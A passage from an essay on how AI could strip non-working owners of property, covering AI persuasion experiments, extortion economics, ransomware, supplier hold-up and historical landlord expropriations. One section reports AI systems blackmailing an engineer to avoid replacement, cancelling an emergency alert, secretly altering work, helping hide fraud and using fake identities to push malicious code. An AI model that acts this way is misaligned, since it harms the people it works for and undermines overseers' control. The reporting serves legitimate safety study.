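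Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

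The fading of persuasion matters less if the decision is permanent. An owner who is persuaded for only a week can sign away her house in that week. But she can rewrite her will until she dies, so a companion would have to keep her persuaded for years.

### What makes AI systems persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes language models persuasive, using 19 models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training it specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point.

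Highly persuasive AI may not remain limited to the richest companies. Extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

The most persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some of what these experiments measured was not persuasion in the strict sense, because it included false statements. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so a law against lying might leave it with most of its power to persuade.

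People changed their views less on questions they already knew well. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI system. Support for the candidate the AI argued for rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. This is still a large effect for one conversation, since political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The couple probably have firmer views about keeping their house than most voters have about a candidate.

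Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Talking to an AI system raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

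If gifts of property work the same way, the widow is more vulnerable than someone who distrusts AI. The companion would only need to get her to act on the affection she already had, not change her opinion of AI. However, giving a signature or a few pence is a much smaller commitment than giving away a house.

### What happens in real conversations

Participants in experiments are paid to talk, so records of ordinary use are a useful check on the results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. When they wrote the paper, Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

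They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the person in these ways.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, with moderate or severe potential in about 8% of them, compared with less than 1% for software. People mostly handed over decisions about personal messages, such as what to write to a partner,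 but financial decisions also came up often.

A low rate per conversation can still matter to a heavy user. Someone who has three conversations a day has 1,095 a year, so at the average rate she would have a severe one about every 14 months. But the real cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, many of them in distress.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People who had acted against their values gave lower ratings, often because they regretted it. A company that trained its systems on such ratings could encourage the problem, although Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's models for scoring answers neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged it.

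The problem also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who leaves ratings. The data cover conversations with one company's product, each assessed separately, so they would not show an adviser taking over someone's affairs over several years. They also don't show anybody losing property.

### Whether people would resist

Sceptics can argue that people are hard to persuade against their interests. People have much more to lose by giving away their house than by changing their mind about a transport policy, and they think harder when more is at stake. They also discount a persuader they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions if they saw it as politically biased. *Testing theories of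 political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The result for interactive messages conflicts with the much larger 2025 study, in which conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message.

Reaching people may be harder than persuading them, since few owners would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot about their property. AI companions and advisers don't have this problem, because their users come back every day by choice.

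Repetition could also make up for fading. Suppose each conversation moves an owner by *s* points and a fraction *k* of the total effect remains by the next one. After many conversations, the effect that remains just before each new one settles at

*sk* / (1 − *k*).

In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If *s* is 10 points, monthly conversations would keep the owner about 7 points from where she started. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80% remains after a week, and weekly conversations would keep her about 39 points away. These estimates assume that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Researchers have not yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up at all.

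Another sceptical reply is that rival advisers would offset each other's influence. If the widow's companion argued for the bequest, her nephew's adviser could argue against it, and she would hear both sides from equally skilled persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap advocacy could help people with little money, because small charities and activists could compete with richer opponents.

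But the widow listens to her companion every evening and to her nephew's adviser perhaps once. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that when both sides use the best systems, power may pass to the companies that supply them, since they decide which positions their systems argue for. Competition between advisers works best when their goals differ. Two advisers might recommend different charities to the widow and still both tell her that AI systems should have more rights. None of these experiments had AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person, so the idea that their influence would cancel out is still a guess.

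### When giving up power could be right

Some transfers of power to AI systems could be justified. An owner who isn't allowed to give her property away doesn't fully own it, and the widow's companion may have done more for her than her heirs did. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and that losing a skill needn't be either. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't lost anything he needs to live by his own values.

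If AI systems had experiences and interests of their own, there would also be a moral case for giving them rights, as defenders of peaceful decline argue. People with power have sometimes given up part of it because others convinced them they should. Britain's all-male Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918, and few people now think those men were manipulated. Treating every transfer to AI systems as dispossession assumes that humans ought to keep everything.

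A justified transfer and a manipulated one could look the same from outside, and the people making them might feel equally sure. Since the effects of persuasion tend to fade, a delay could help tell the two apart. The widow might have to confirm a large lifetime gift six months later, after talking to someone with no stake in it and spending some weeks away from the companion. Voters could start by giving AI systems limited rights, such as protection from cruelty, and see what happens. Voting rights are much harder to try out because the new voters could block their repeal.

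## Blackmail and other threats

A threat, unlike persuasion, can work without changing the owner's mind about the deal. The widow could know all the facts, dislike the deal as much as ever and still sign over her house, because refusing would leave her worse off.

Extortion means getting property or obedience by threatening to harm someone. Blackmail is extortion in which the harm is usually the exposure of a secret. It is a slightly odd crime because telling a woman about her husband's affair is generally legal, and so is asking him for money, but asking him for money in exchange for keeping the affair secret from her is illegal in most countries. Hard bargaining differs from extortion because the side insisting on harsh terms doesn't threaten to leave the other worse off than if they had never dealt with each other.

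### What makes a proposal a threat

A proposal usually counts as a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than if it had never been made. A man who says he will cut the couple's heating pipe unless they pay him $500 is making a threat. A company that proposes to heat their house for $500 a month is making an offer, even in January and even if nobody else sells heating, because refusing would leave them no colder than if the company had never called.

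"Otherwise" can mean different things, though. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, and most people would call it a threat.

Dependence on AI would produce many cases where it is unclear whether a demand is a threat or hard bargaining. Suppose a company has heated the couple's house for ten years at $100 a month. They have removed their old boiler, and nobody in town repairs boilers any more. The company now wants $500 a month and will disconnect them if they refuse. This looks like a threat because they would be worse off than last month. But if their contract has ended, the company may owe them nothing, and its demand looks more like hard bargaining, though they lose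 the same amount of money.

### When it makes sense to pay

Suppose someone threatens a harm that would cost the victim *L*, and she thinks it will happen with probability *p* if she refuses to pay. Refusing costs her *pL* on average, so she is better off paying any demand below *pL*, provided that paying ends the threat. With *L* = 100 and *p* = 0.3, she would pay up to 30. She might pay more if she especially fears a large loss.

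Paying often doesn't end the threat, because a blackmailer can keep a copy of the photographs. If payment only lowers the probability of harm from *p* to *q*, it is worth (*p* − *q*)*L* to the victim.

| Situation | Harm | Chance if she refuses | Chance if she pays | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| The threatener might do it anyway | 100 | 30% | 10% | 20 |
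| The threatener usually follows through | 100 | 90% | 0% | 90 |
| The victim has a good backup | 20 | 30% | 0% | 6 |

If she pays, the blackmailer also learns that she is willing to pay. Suppose that in the basic case there is an even chance of another demand, and that she would lose the full 30 to it. She then expects to lose 15 later, so she should pay the first demand only if it is below 15. If another demand is certain, paying only delays the loss of 30.

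The value of *p* depends on whether the threatener would follow through. A blackmailer who exposes a secret has nothing left to sell and may attract the police, so a blackmailer with only one victim has little reason to do it. Having a thousand victims gives the blackmailer more reason, because exposing one frightens the others. An AI system could threaten that many people at once. It could also set up a program to publish the files automatically unless the money arrived, so that victims could no longer expect it to back down if they refused to pay.

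A victim with a reputation for never paying is a poor target, but that reputation is hard to keep. Once a threat arrives, paying looks sensible if the demand is smaller than the expected loss from refusing, and much of the benefit of refusing goes to other people, who receive fewer threats. If making a threat costs $5 and a payment brings in $30, threats are profitable only when more than one victim in six pays. If AI cut the cost of a threat to $0.01, that threshold would fall to one in 3,000. Refusing would then deter threats only if almost everyone did it, or if the threatener could tell in advance who would pay.

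### How often victims pay

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays, and the attackers often steal a copy first. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, reported that 85% of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 but only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. When attackers had stolen data without locking anything, 19% of victims paid. Better backups probably explain part of the decline. Victims also have good reason to doubt a criminal's promise to delete stolen files. Coveware's figures cover only organisations that sought its help, so the rate among all victims could differ.

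Attackers can still make a lot of money from the minority who pay. The median payment in that quarter was $140,000. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, put total ransomware payments at about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023.

Paying blackmailers does not always end the threat. In 2024, UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom after criminals stole data from its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes billions of American medical transactions a year. Within weeks, a second criminal group claimed to have the data and demanded more money.

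In sextortion, criminals threaten to share real or fake sexual images of the victim. The FBI received nearly 55,000 complaints about it in 2024, with losses of about $33 million, or roughly $600 per complaint. These figures don't show how often people pay, because some complain without having paid and others pay but are too ashamed to complain.

### Threats against households and whole societies

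A blackmailer with a secret usually has power over one person or family. The records of the widow's AI companion probably contain things she wouldn't want her children to read. Even if the companion never threatened her, someone who stole the records could. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen therapy records from the Finnish company Vastaamo demanded about €450,000 from it. When the company didn't pay, he wrote to thousands of patients and demanded €200 from each.

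Non-producing owners would be safer than workers in one respect, because nobody could threaten to get them sacked. But, as with scams, they couldn't earn back what they paid a blackmailer. Blackmailers might also threaten to report people living on transfer income, truthfully or falsely, for breaking the rules for receiving it.

If only AI systems could run the power grid and the water supply, whoever controlled those systems could threaten a whole society with losing both. The harm would be so large that a government might pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of it. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion would justify paying up to $10 billion. The couple, who could refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer, couldn't make that decision for their city.

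Nurses on strike withhold work they are free to withhold, and most people regard that as hard bargaining rather than extortion. If AI systems had a legal right to refuse work, a strike by them might be legitimate too. But nurses lose wages during a strike, which limits how long they can hold out. Once AI has fully replaced human workers, AI systems or their owners might lose very little by cutting off people who produce nothing and account for a small part of spending, which would make their threat more credible.

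### How dependence becomes leverage

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho opens *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a hundred-year lease on Ohio. It threatens to give its knowledge to China if the government refuses. Later it supplies a plan to clear the national debt within a year and warns that any departure from it will wreck the global economy. The government departs from the plan and the economy collapses. The yogurt then demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue, and uses that power to build a space agency and leave Earth.

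The yogurt gets all this without violence, because each refusal would leave the government worse off than the last. It had expected the government to lack the discipline to follow the plan, and had set up the crisis in order to sell the solution. Because the economy has already collapsed, the rescue looks like an offer, but the deal is closer to extortion when compared with what the country would have had without that trap.

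Carvalho prefers to read the yogurt as the human elite that could come to control AI, and his argument doesn't require an AI system with plans of its own. He assumes the best AI stays expensive and proprietary, so a few companies supply most of it. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt these companies from ordinary rules, finance them and protect their secrets, until the industry and the security services are hard to separate. Meanwhile, other firms reorganise their work around AI they don't own.

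These firms then face what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one side makes a change that is costly to reverse and the other uses this to demand better terms. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with human staff and 130 with AI, before paying for the AI. At first, the supplier can't charge more than 30. Once the firm has dismissed its staff, it might earn only 40 without AI, so the supplier can charge up to 90. The firm would be left with 40, even though it agreed to every contract. A careful firm would insist on a fixed price before dismissing anyone, but that only helps if a court can enforce the contract against the supplier.

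Carvalho extends the argument from prices to politics. AI companies could punish people or organisations they disliked by denying them access to the best models. They could also secretly give them worse service, and the victims might struggle to prove that anyone had tampered with their AI agents. American companies could withdraw AI labour from other countries, which he compares to a national strike. As income tax revenue fell, governments would need to make a deal with the AI sector over taxes, which would give the sector more say in what the state pays for. The couple's monthly payment could be part of that deal.

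Carvalho presented this as a worst case and said that competition would weaken the threat. If AI became cheap, countries and even individuals could run their own systems, and threatening to cut them off would have little effect. He thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But he warned that governments might restrict AI for security reasons, which would protect the leading companies from competitors.

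A company that cut off a customer today might lose that customer to a rival, so the leading companies would probably have to act together. Cheap AI would make this harder, but would also let more people make threats of their own.

### AI systems that made threats

AI systems have also made threats on their own in experiments. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the set-up for Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read internal emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

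VentureBeat quotes a message in which a model threatened to send details of an affair to the board and others, then added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

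These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm. They also called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". But the models found leverage in a set of emails and used it without anyone telling them to.

The instructions strongly affected how often models blackmailed in later tests. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the experiment on small models. Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs with the standard instructions, 8% with added safety instructions and 68% when told that all strategies were acceptable. The figures for Gemma 3 12B were 28%, 15% and 61%.

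Many newer models refuse to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful actions in 48 runs of a blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario, although some responses ran out of space before they finished. Zero in 48 is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 6%.

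A model might also learn to pass a well-known test without becoming safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's post, found that training on scenarios similar to the test reduced bad behaviour in it but didn't improve results on a broader assessment. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with about 1/28 of the data, and also improved results on the broader assessment.

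They think the earlier models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. If they're right, blackmail would be easier to train away than a settled desire for power. But Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six companies. In simulations, some models secretly changed work they objected to or helped a user hide fraud. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so their results don't show how common it is in normal use.

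In a real case, an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, after he rejected its code. The attack was meant to make him reverse the decision. This was coercive, but it wasn't standard blackmail, because the agent didn't offer to stay silent in return for his agreement.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a security test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent used deception and social pressure, but AISI reported no threat to harm the maintainer.

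AISI had given the agent internet access and turned off some safeguards, and it isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought human vigilance had only narrowly prevented worse outcomes in several cases.

No AI system in these cases demanded property for itself. The evidence that AI systems can use pressure to finish a task or avoid replacement is stronger than the evidence that they would use it to get rich.

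### Defences against threats

Redundancy reduces the harm a threatener can do. If the couple's city could switch to another AI supplier, it would have less reason to pay the first one. The suppliers would have to be independent, since two companies that rent the same model could both lose it on the same day. For the same reason, Carvalho wants democratic countries outside the United States to develop their own AI systems. He also wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a person or company controls, as well as the effect on prices. But spare capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful when nobody is making threats.

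Some governments ban ransom payments to make refusal credible. North Carolina and Florida forbid public agencies to pay ransomware attackers, and in 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Italy passed a law in 1991 that froze the assets of kidnap victims' families. Kidnappings for ransom later became rare, but they had been falling since the late 1970s, and the law gave families a reason to hide the crime from the police.

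A ban on giving in to threats probably works better when the target is a single organisation than when it is a whole country. A government can let one company lose its files to discourage future attacks. If every hospital lost power, the legislature might repeal the ban the same day, and attackers could predict this.

Countries could also keep enough people trained to run essential services by hand. After full replacement, nobody would do this work for a living, so governments would have to pay people to practise. Carvalho expects skills to decline before then, because students have less reason to learn what AI does better, which leaves fewer people able to teach. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. A small trained reserve couldn't run a modern economy, but it might keep water and hospitals going at a reduced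 level while the government negotiated or repaired the system.

For a household, storing less private data may be the easiest defence. If Vastaamo had deleted its patients' records before the hack, the hacker couldn't have used them to threaten the patients. The widow's companion could keep its memory on a device in her house, or delete old conversations, although she might enjoy talking to it less if it forgot things. Deleting records wouldn't stop threats based on fake images. But if fakes became common enough, people might stop believing real images too, and a blackmailer would have less to threaten her with.

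## Landlords dispossessed after communist takeovers

A revolutionary government can abolish the law of ownership and make every title worthless, whereas a blackmailer takes property from one victim at a time and leaves the law as it was. The landlords of twentieth-century Russia, China and North Vietnam are a fairly close historical match for non-producing owners, because many of them lived on rent while other people farmed the land. New communist governments took their land without paying for it. In China, even the lowest estimates put the number of people who died in the process at around 200,000, and some historians think it was several million.

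### Russia's estates

Russian landlords had been selling land for decades before the revolution. Bernstein, a scholar of peasant societies, cites an estimate that the gentry sold nearly a third of its land between 1877 and 1905, much of it to peasant communes. These were ordinary sales, and the sellers kept the money.

In 1905, peasants began seizing land and grain and burning manor houses. *Peasant Conditions on the Eve of Reform* counts 17 rural actions in January, 492 in June, 71 in September, when peasants had a harvest to bring in, and 796 in November. The tsar's government still had troops to send, and it largely regained control.

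By the autumn of 1917, the tsar had abdicated, soldiers were deserting, and a provisional government kept postponing a decision on land while peasants seized the estates. The Bolsheviks overthrew that government on 7 November. The next day, Lenin's *Report on Land* presented the Congress of Soviets with a decree abolishing landlords' ownership "forthwith without any compensation".

A set of rules attached to the decree, compiled from 242 local peasant petitions, banned the sale, lease and mortgage of land. Anyone could use land if they farmed it with their own family, but nobody could hire labour. Peasants too old or ill to farm would lose their land and receive a state pension instead. People who suffered from the change could get public support only while they adapted to it. The couple would probably have kept a house with a garden, because the rules left household plots with their present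 users, but they would have lost any field they rented out.

The Socialist-Revolutionaries, a rival party, had drafted much of this, and Lenin told the Congress that he didn't mind. He wanted peasants to feel certain that there were "no more landowners in the countryside". The Central Executive Committee's February law, *Socializing the Land* (1918), closed a possible loophole by ruling out any compensation to former owners, "open or secret".

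Peasants carried out most of the redistribution themselves through their village communes, which often left the landlord's family a plot if the family would work it. Many landlords fled anyway, some to areas held by the anti-Bolshevik White armies. When the Whites captured a district, landlords sometimes came back with them to reclaim their estates. This probably hurt the Whites. Bernstein quotes the historian Orlando Figes, who found that the Red Army could usually recruit in villages just behind its front lines because peasants feared the landowners' return.

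### Former nobles in Soviet society

Landlords who stayed in Russia lost the vote as well as their land, because the 1918 constitution denied it to "non-toiling" people. Rendle explains in *The Problems of 'Becoming Soviet'* that people who lost the vote were also more likely to lose jobs, housing, rations and places in education. Many former nobles then found work, which should have ended their exclusion, but amendments in 1924 and 1926 extended the rule to people who had lived on unearned income or hired labour before the revolution. Between a quarter and a half of those who appealed against losing the vote succeeded, but few nobles tried, because it was much harder to dispute their ancestry than to dispute a claim that they had been traders.

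Work helped people survive. Ekaterina Meshcherskaia's mother, a princess, found a job as a cook at a waterworks near Moscow. The managers noticed that she could read and write and made her a supervisor, while Ekaterina earned money teaching the piano. The new state was short of educated people, and former nobles knew languages, law and administration. Rendle relies on personal accounts by people like these, so his evidence overrepresents those who lived long enough to write one.

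Others pooled what they had. By 1919, 24 members of the Bobrinskoi, Golitsyn and Trubetskoi families were living on an estate at Bogoroditsk, south of Moscow. They taught in schools, worked in offices and bartered with peasants for food. A friendly local official could protect such a group for a time, but the twin brothers of Lev Bobrinskoi, whose family had owned the estate, were shot dead in 1920, and Lev died in a Bolshevik prison in 1922. In 1925 the government ordered the eviction of former landlords who still lived on their old estates.

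### War communism and who paid for it

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised factories, seized grain from peasants and tried to suppress private trade, policies known as war communism. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi uses war communism as his example of what total expropriation does to an economy. He cites falls of 80% in industrial output, 40% in the grain harvest, about two thirds in urban wages and almost 60% in the population of Moscow and St Petersburg.

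In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) estimate that Russia's national income was nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917 and more than three fifths below it in 1921. Output per person halved between 1917 and 1919. They also cite a lower figure for wages than Assadi does. By the end of the civil war, money wages bought 4% of what they had before the world war, and workers lived on barter and on public and private stocks of goods.

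They also blame Bolshevik policy more than the fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry happened in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between the main armies in 1919, and the losses were concentrated in the sectors that the state took over. This is good evidence, but the records for 1918 are the worst in the series, and factories also lost their military orders when Russia left the world war that year, which would have cut output under any government.

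The grain seizures gave peasants no reason to grow more than they ate. Three terrible harvests in a row led to the famine of 1921. Markevich and Harrison put excess deaths from 1914 to 1923 at 13 million, only an eighth of them on the battlefields of World War I. The Bolsheviks restored private trade in 1921, but income per person didn't clearly pass its 1913 level until 1934.

However, most of this damage came from taking things from the people who produced them. Peasants already farmed much of the landlords' land as tenants, and they kept farming it after the landlords left. National income figures can't isolate the effect of seizing the estates, but the worst losses were in nationalised industry, and farming suffered because the state took the peasants' crops. In the seizure condition, Q (the output a taker loses) was very large for factories and peasant farms and probably small for landlords'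 estates. War communism is therefore weaker evidence that expropriating people who produce nothing would be ruinous.

### Land reform in China

China's Communists distinguished owners from producers more carefully. They took land from landlords in the areas they controlled during the civil war of the late 1940s, and extended the policy to most of the country by 1952. Before dividing anything, they sorted every rural household into a class according to how it made its living. The shares below are the government's figures for 1950.

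| Class | How the household lived | Share of households | Share of farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | Rented out land or hired labourers, and did not farm | 3.8% | 38.3% |
| Rich peasants | Farmed, but also rented out land or hired labourers | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| Middle peasants | Farmed their own land | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| Poor peasants and labourers | Worked partly or wholly for others | 57.4% | 14.3% |
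| Other | Various | 6.5% | 2.9% |

Landlords were not necessarily rich by foreign standards, and the average landlord household owned about 24 acres. The label depended on whether the household worked. Under the 1950 rules, a family generally avoided it if one member did essential farm labour for at least a third of the year.

The process usually began when a team of party workers arrived in a village and drew up the class list. They then encouraged poor villagers to "speak bitterness", meaning to describe in public what landlords had done to them. Activists rehearsed with women by playing the landlord. At a struggle meeting, villagers accused the landlord face to face, and some meetings ended in beatings or killings. Finally, the village shared out the landlord's land, draught animals, tools, surplus grain and surplus housing.

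Mao Zedong wanted peasants, rather than the police, to act against the landlords. He thought that peasants who had killed their oppressors would be permanently committed to the revolution. Giving out land also helped him recruit soldiers. Instructions of May 1946 gave soldiers' dependents high priority for land, and millions of peasants who received land joined the Communist army or carried supplies for it.

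The party's treatment of landlords depended heavily on how threatened it felt. The same 1946 instructions promised extra land to landlords who had resisted the Japanese. A harsher law in October 1947 took land from rich peasants too. Killings surged in early 1948, and party leaders then told their teams to attack fewer people. After the party won the civil war, the Land Reform Law of 1950 let landlords keep their commercial businesses and protected rich peasants, whose output the party wanted. But the Korean War made leaders fear that landlords would help an enemy, and in 1951 Mao told officials not to correct "excesses" too soon.

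According to the government, about 300 million peasants received about 47 million hectares, nearly half of China's farmland. In 1954, landlords made up 2.4% of households and held 2.2% of the land. Most surviving landlords had a plot to farm similar to other households' plots.

Estimates of the deaths in China's land reform vary by a factor of more than ten. The historian Benedict Stavis put them at 200,000 to 800,000. Denis Twitchett, John King Fairbank and Roderick MacFarquhar estimated one to two million executions, while Lee Feigon wrote that two to five million landlords had died. These deaths are hard to separate from those in a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" in the same years. Maurice Meisner's figure of two million executions covers both, as does the 830,000 that Premier Zhou Enlai gave the journalist Edgar Snow. A deputy security minister reported 712,000 executions in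 the campaign against counter-revolutionaries alone. The historian Yang Kuisong thinks that number is too low, because local officials hid executions after Mao criticised the scale of the killing.

About 21.9 million people lived in landlord households. If all the dead came from that group, 200,000 deaths would mean that about one person in 110 died, and five million would mean nearly one in four. Some victims belonged to other classes, so the true rates for landlord families would be somewhat lower.

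Farm output rose between 1949 and 1952, though much of this was recovery after years of war. China took land from people who didn't farm it and gave it to people who did, and production didn't collapse as it had in Russia. But in a survey of five villages in Shanxi province, about a third of the households that had become poorer were still wary of putting effort into farming.

From 1953 the Chinese Communist Party pushed peasants into cooperatives and then into communes, so families who had received landlords' land lost control of it within a few years. The communes of the Great Leap Forward helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions. Soviet peasants had also gained land when landlords were expropriated, and from 1929 they lost it to collective farms.

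### North Vietnam

North Vietnam copied China's methods, with help from Chinese advisers, between 1953 and 1956. One of the first landlords to die was the businesswoman Nguyễn Thị Năm. The party made an example of her even though she had given money and shelter to the communist-led independence movement and had sons in its army.

The historian Edwin Moise estimated between 3,000 and 15,000 executions, far below earlier claims of 50,000 or more. Many victims weren't landlords, because party teams felt pressure to find landlords in every village. In 1956 the government admitted serious errors, released prisoners and reclassified many families. The party's general secretary, Trường Chinh, lost his post. The correction helped people wrongly labeled as landlords, but actual landlords didn't get their estates back.

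### The order of events

The dispossessions followed roughly the same sequence:

1. The state that enforced the landlords' titles lost a war or lost control of its army.
2. The new rulers defined a class by how it made its living.
3. They encouraged the people who worked the land to act against that class.
4. They refused to pay compensation.
5. They kept treating former owners and their children as suspect long after the land had gone.

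Some landlords lost their land before the communists had secured power. Russian peasants were seizing estates before the Bolsheviks took over. In China, land reform helped the communists win the civil war and continued after their victory. North Vietnam's rulers began land reform while they were still fighting the French.

Even after the land was taken, a Chinese landlord's son who had never collected rent could inherit his father's class label, which could keep him out of university, the army or a good job. The party removed most of these labels only in 1979. They weren't needed to take the land, but the rulers seem to have feared that former owners would act against them if the regime weakened. They had some reason to, since landlords' militias had returned to villages with Nationalist troops during the civil war and killed and extorted civilians.

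### What landlords had already lost

Confiscation often came after years of smaller losses. During the war against Japan, China's Communists generally let landlords in the areas they held keep their land, but reduced rents and interest, made landlords return tenants' deposits and taxed wealthier households more heavily. Some landlords sold their land. Inflation in the 1940s also destroyed the value of savings and fixed debts, though landlords who collected rent in grain were partly protected.

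Rent limits take wealth from landowners while leaving them legal title to the land. If a field brings in $50 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return, the field is worth $1,000. If the government limits the rent to $37.50, buyers will pay only $750. The owner has lost a quarter of the field's value, and the state can now buy it for less. A cap on dividends would lower the value of the couple's shares in the same way.

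These earlier losses also weakened landlords politically. A family that collected less rent could support fewer dependents, hire fewer guards and do fewer favours for officials. But gradual loss didn't always end in confiscation. Britain's aristocrats faced rising taxes for decades and mostly stayed rich, because the state that taxed them kept enforcing their property rights.

### Compensated reform in Japan and Taiwan

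Landlords in Japan and Taiwan also lost most of the land they rented out, at about the same time as those in China, but they kept their lives and civil rights.

In 1946, the American occupation authorities in Japan pushed through a land reform. The government bought all the land of absentee landlords and, in most of the country, any land beyond about one hectare that a resident landlord rented out. It then sold the land to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10%. Elected local committees ran the process, each made up of five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land.

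The compensation was worth very little because the government fixed the price in yen and paid largely in bonds, just as inflation was destroying the currency's value. The sociologist Ronald Dore calculated that the price of a standard plot of rice land would have bought more than 3,000 packets of cigarettes in 1939 and 13 in 1948. Wartime controls on rent and rice prices had already reduced landlords' incomes. Landlords sued, and in 1953 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the payment was adequate. But they could still organise and vote, and in 1965 parliament granted them a further payment.

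Taiwan's landlords did better. In 1949 the Nationalist government limited rents to 37.5% of the main crop, down from around half. In 1953 it bought each landlord's rented land above about three hectares of average rice field, for 2.5 times the yearly harvest of the main crop. That was nearly seven years' income at the new rent (2.5 / 0.375), towards the lower end of what the samurai received for their stipends. Landlords got 70% of it in bonds that paid out in rice or sweet potatoes, which protected them from inflation, and 30% in shares in four state companies, including Taiwan Cement. Many small landlords sold the shares cheaply, but some large families kept theirs and became industrialists.

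In both places, the people in charge had little land of their own to protect, since the Americans owned none in Japan and the Nationalist leaders had come from mainland China. Sympathy among landowners therefore can't explain the gentler treatment. Both governments wanted to give tenants a reason to reject communism and to keep an economy based on private property, which would have been harder if they had seized the land without compensation. They placed a high value on N, the trust that other owners would lose from such a seizure.

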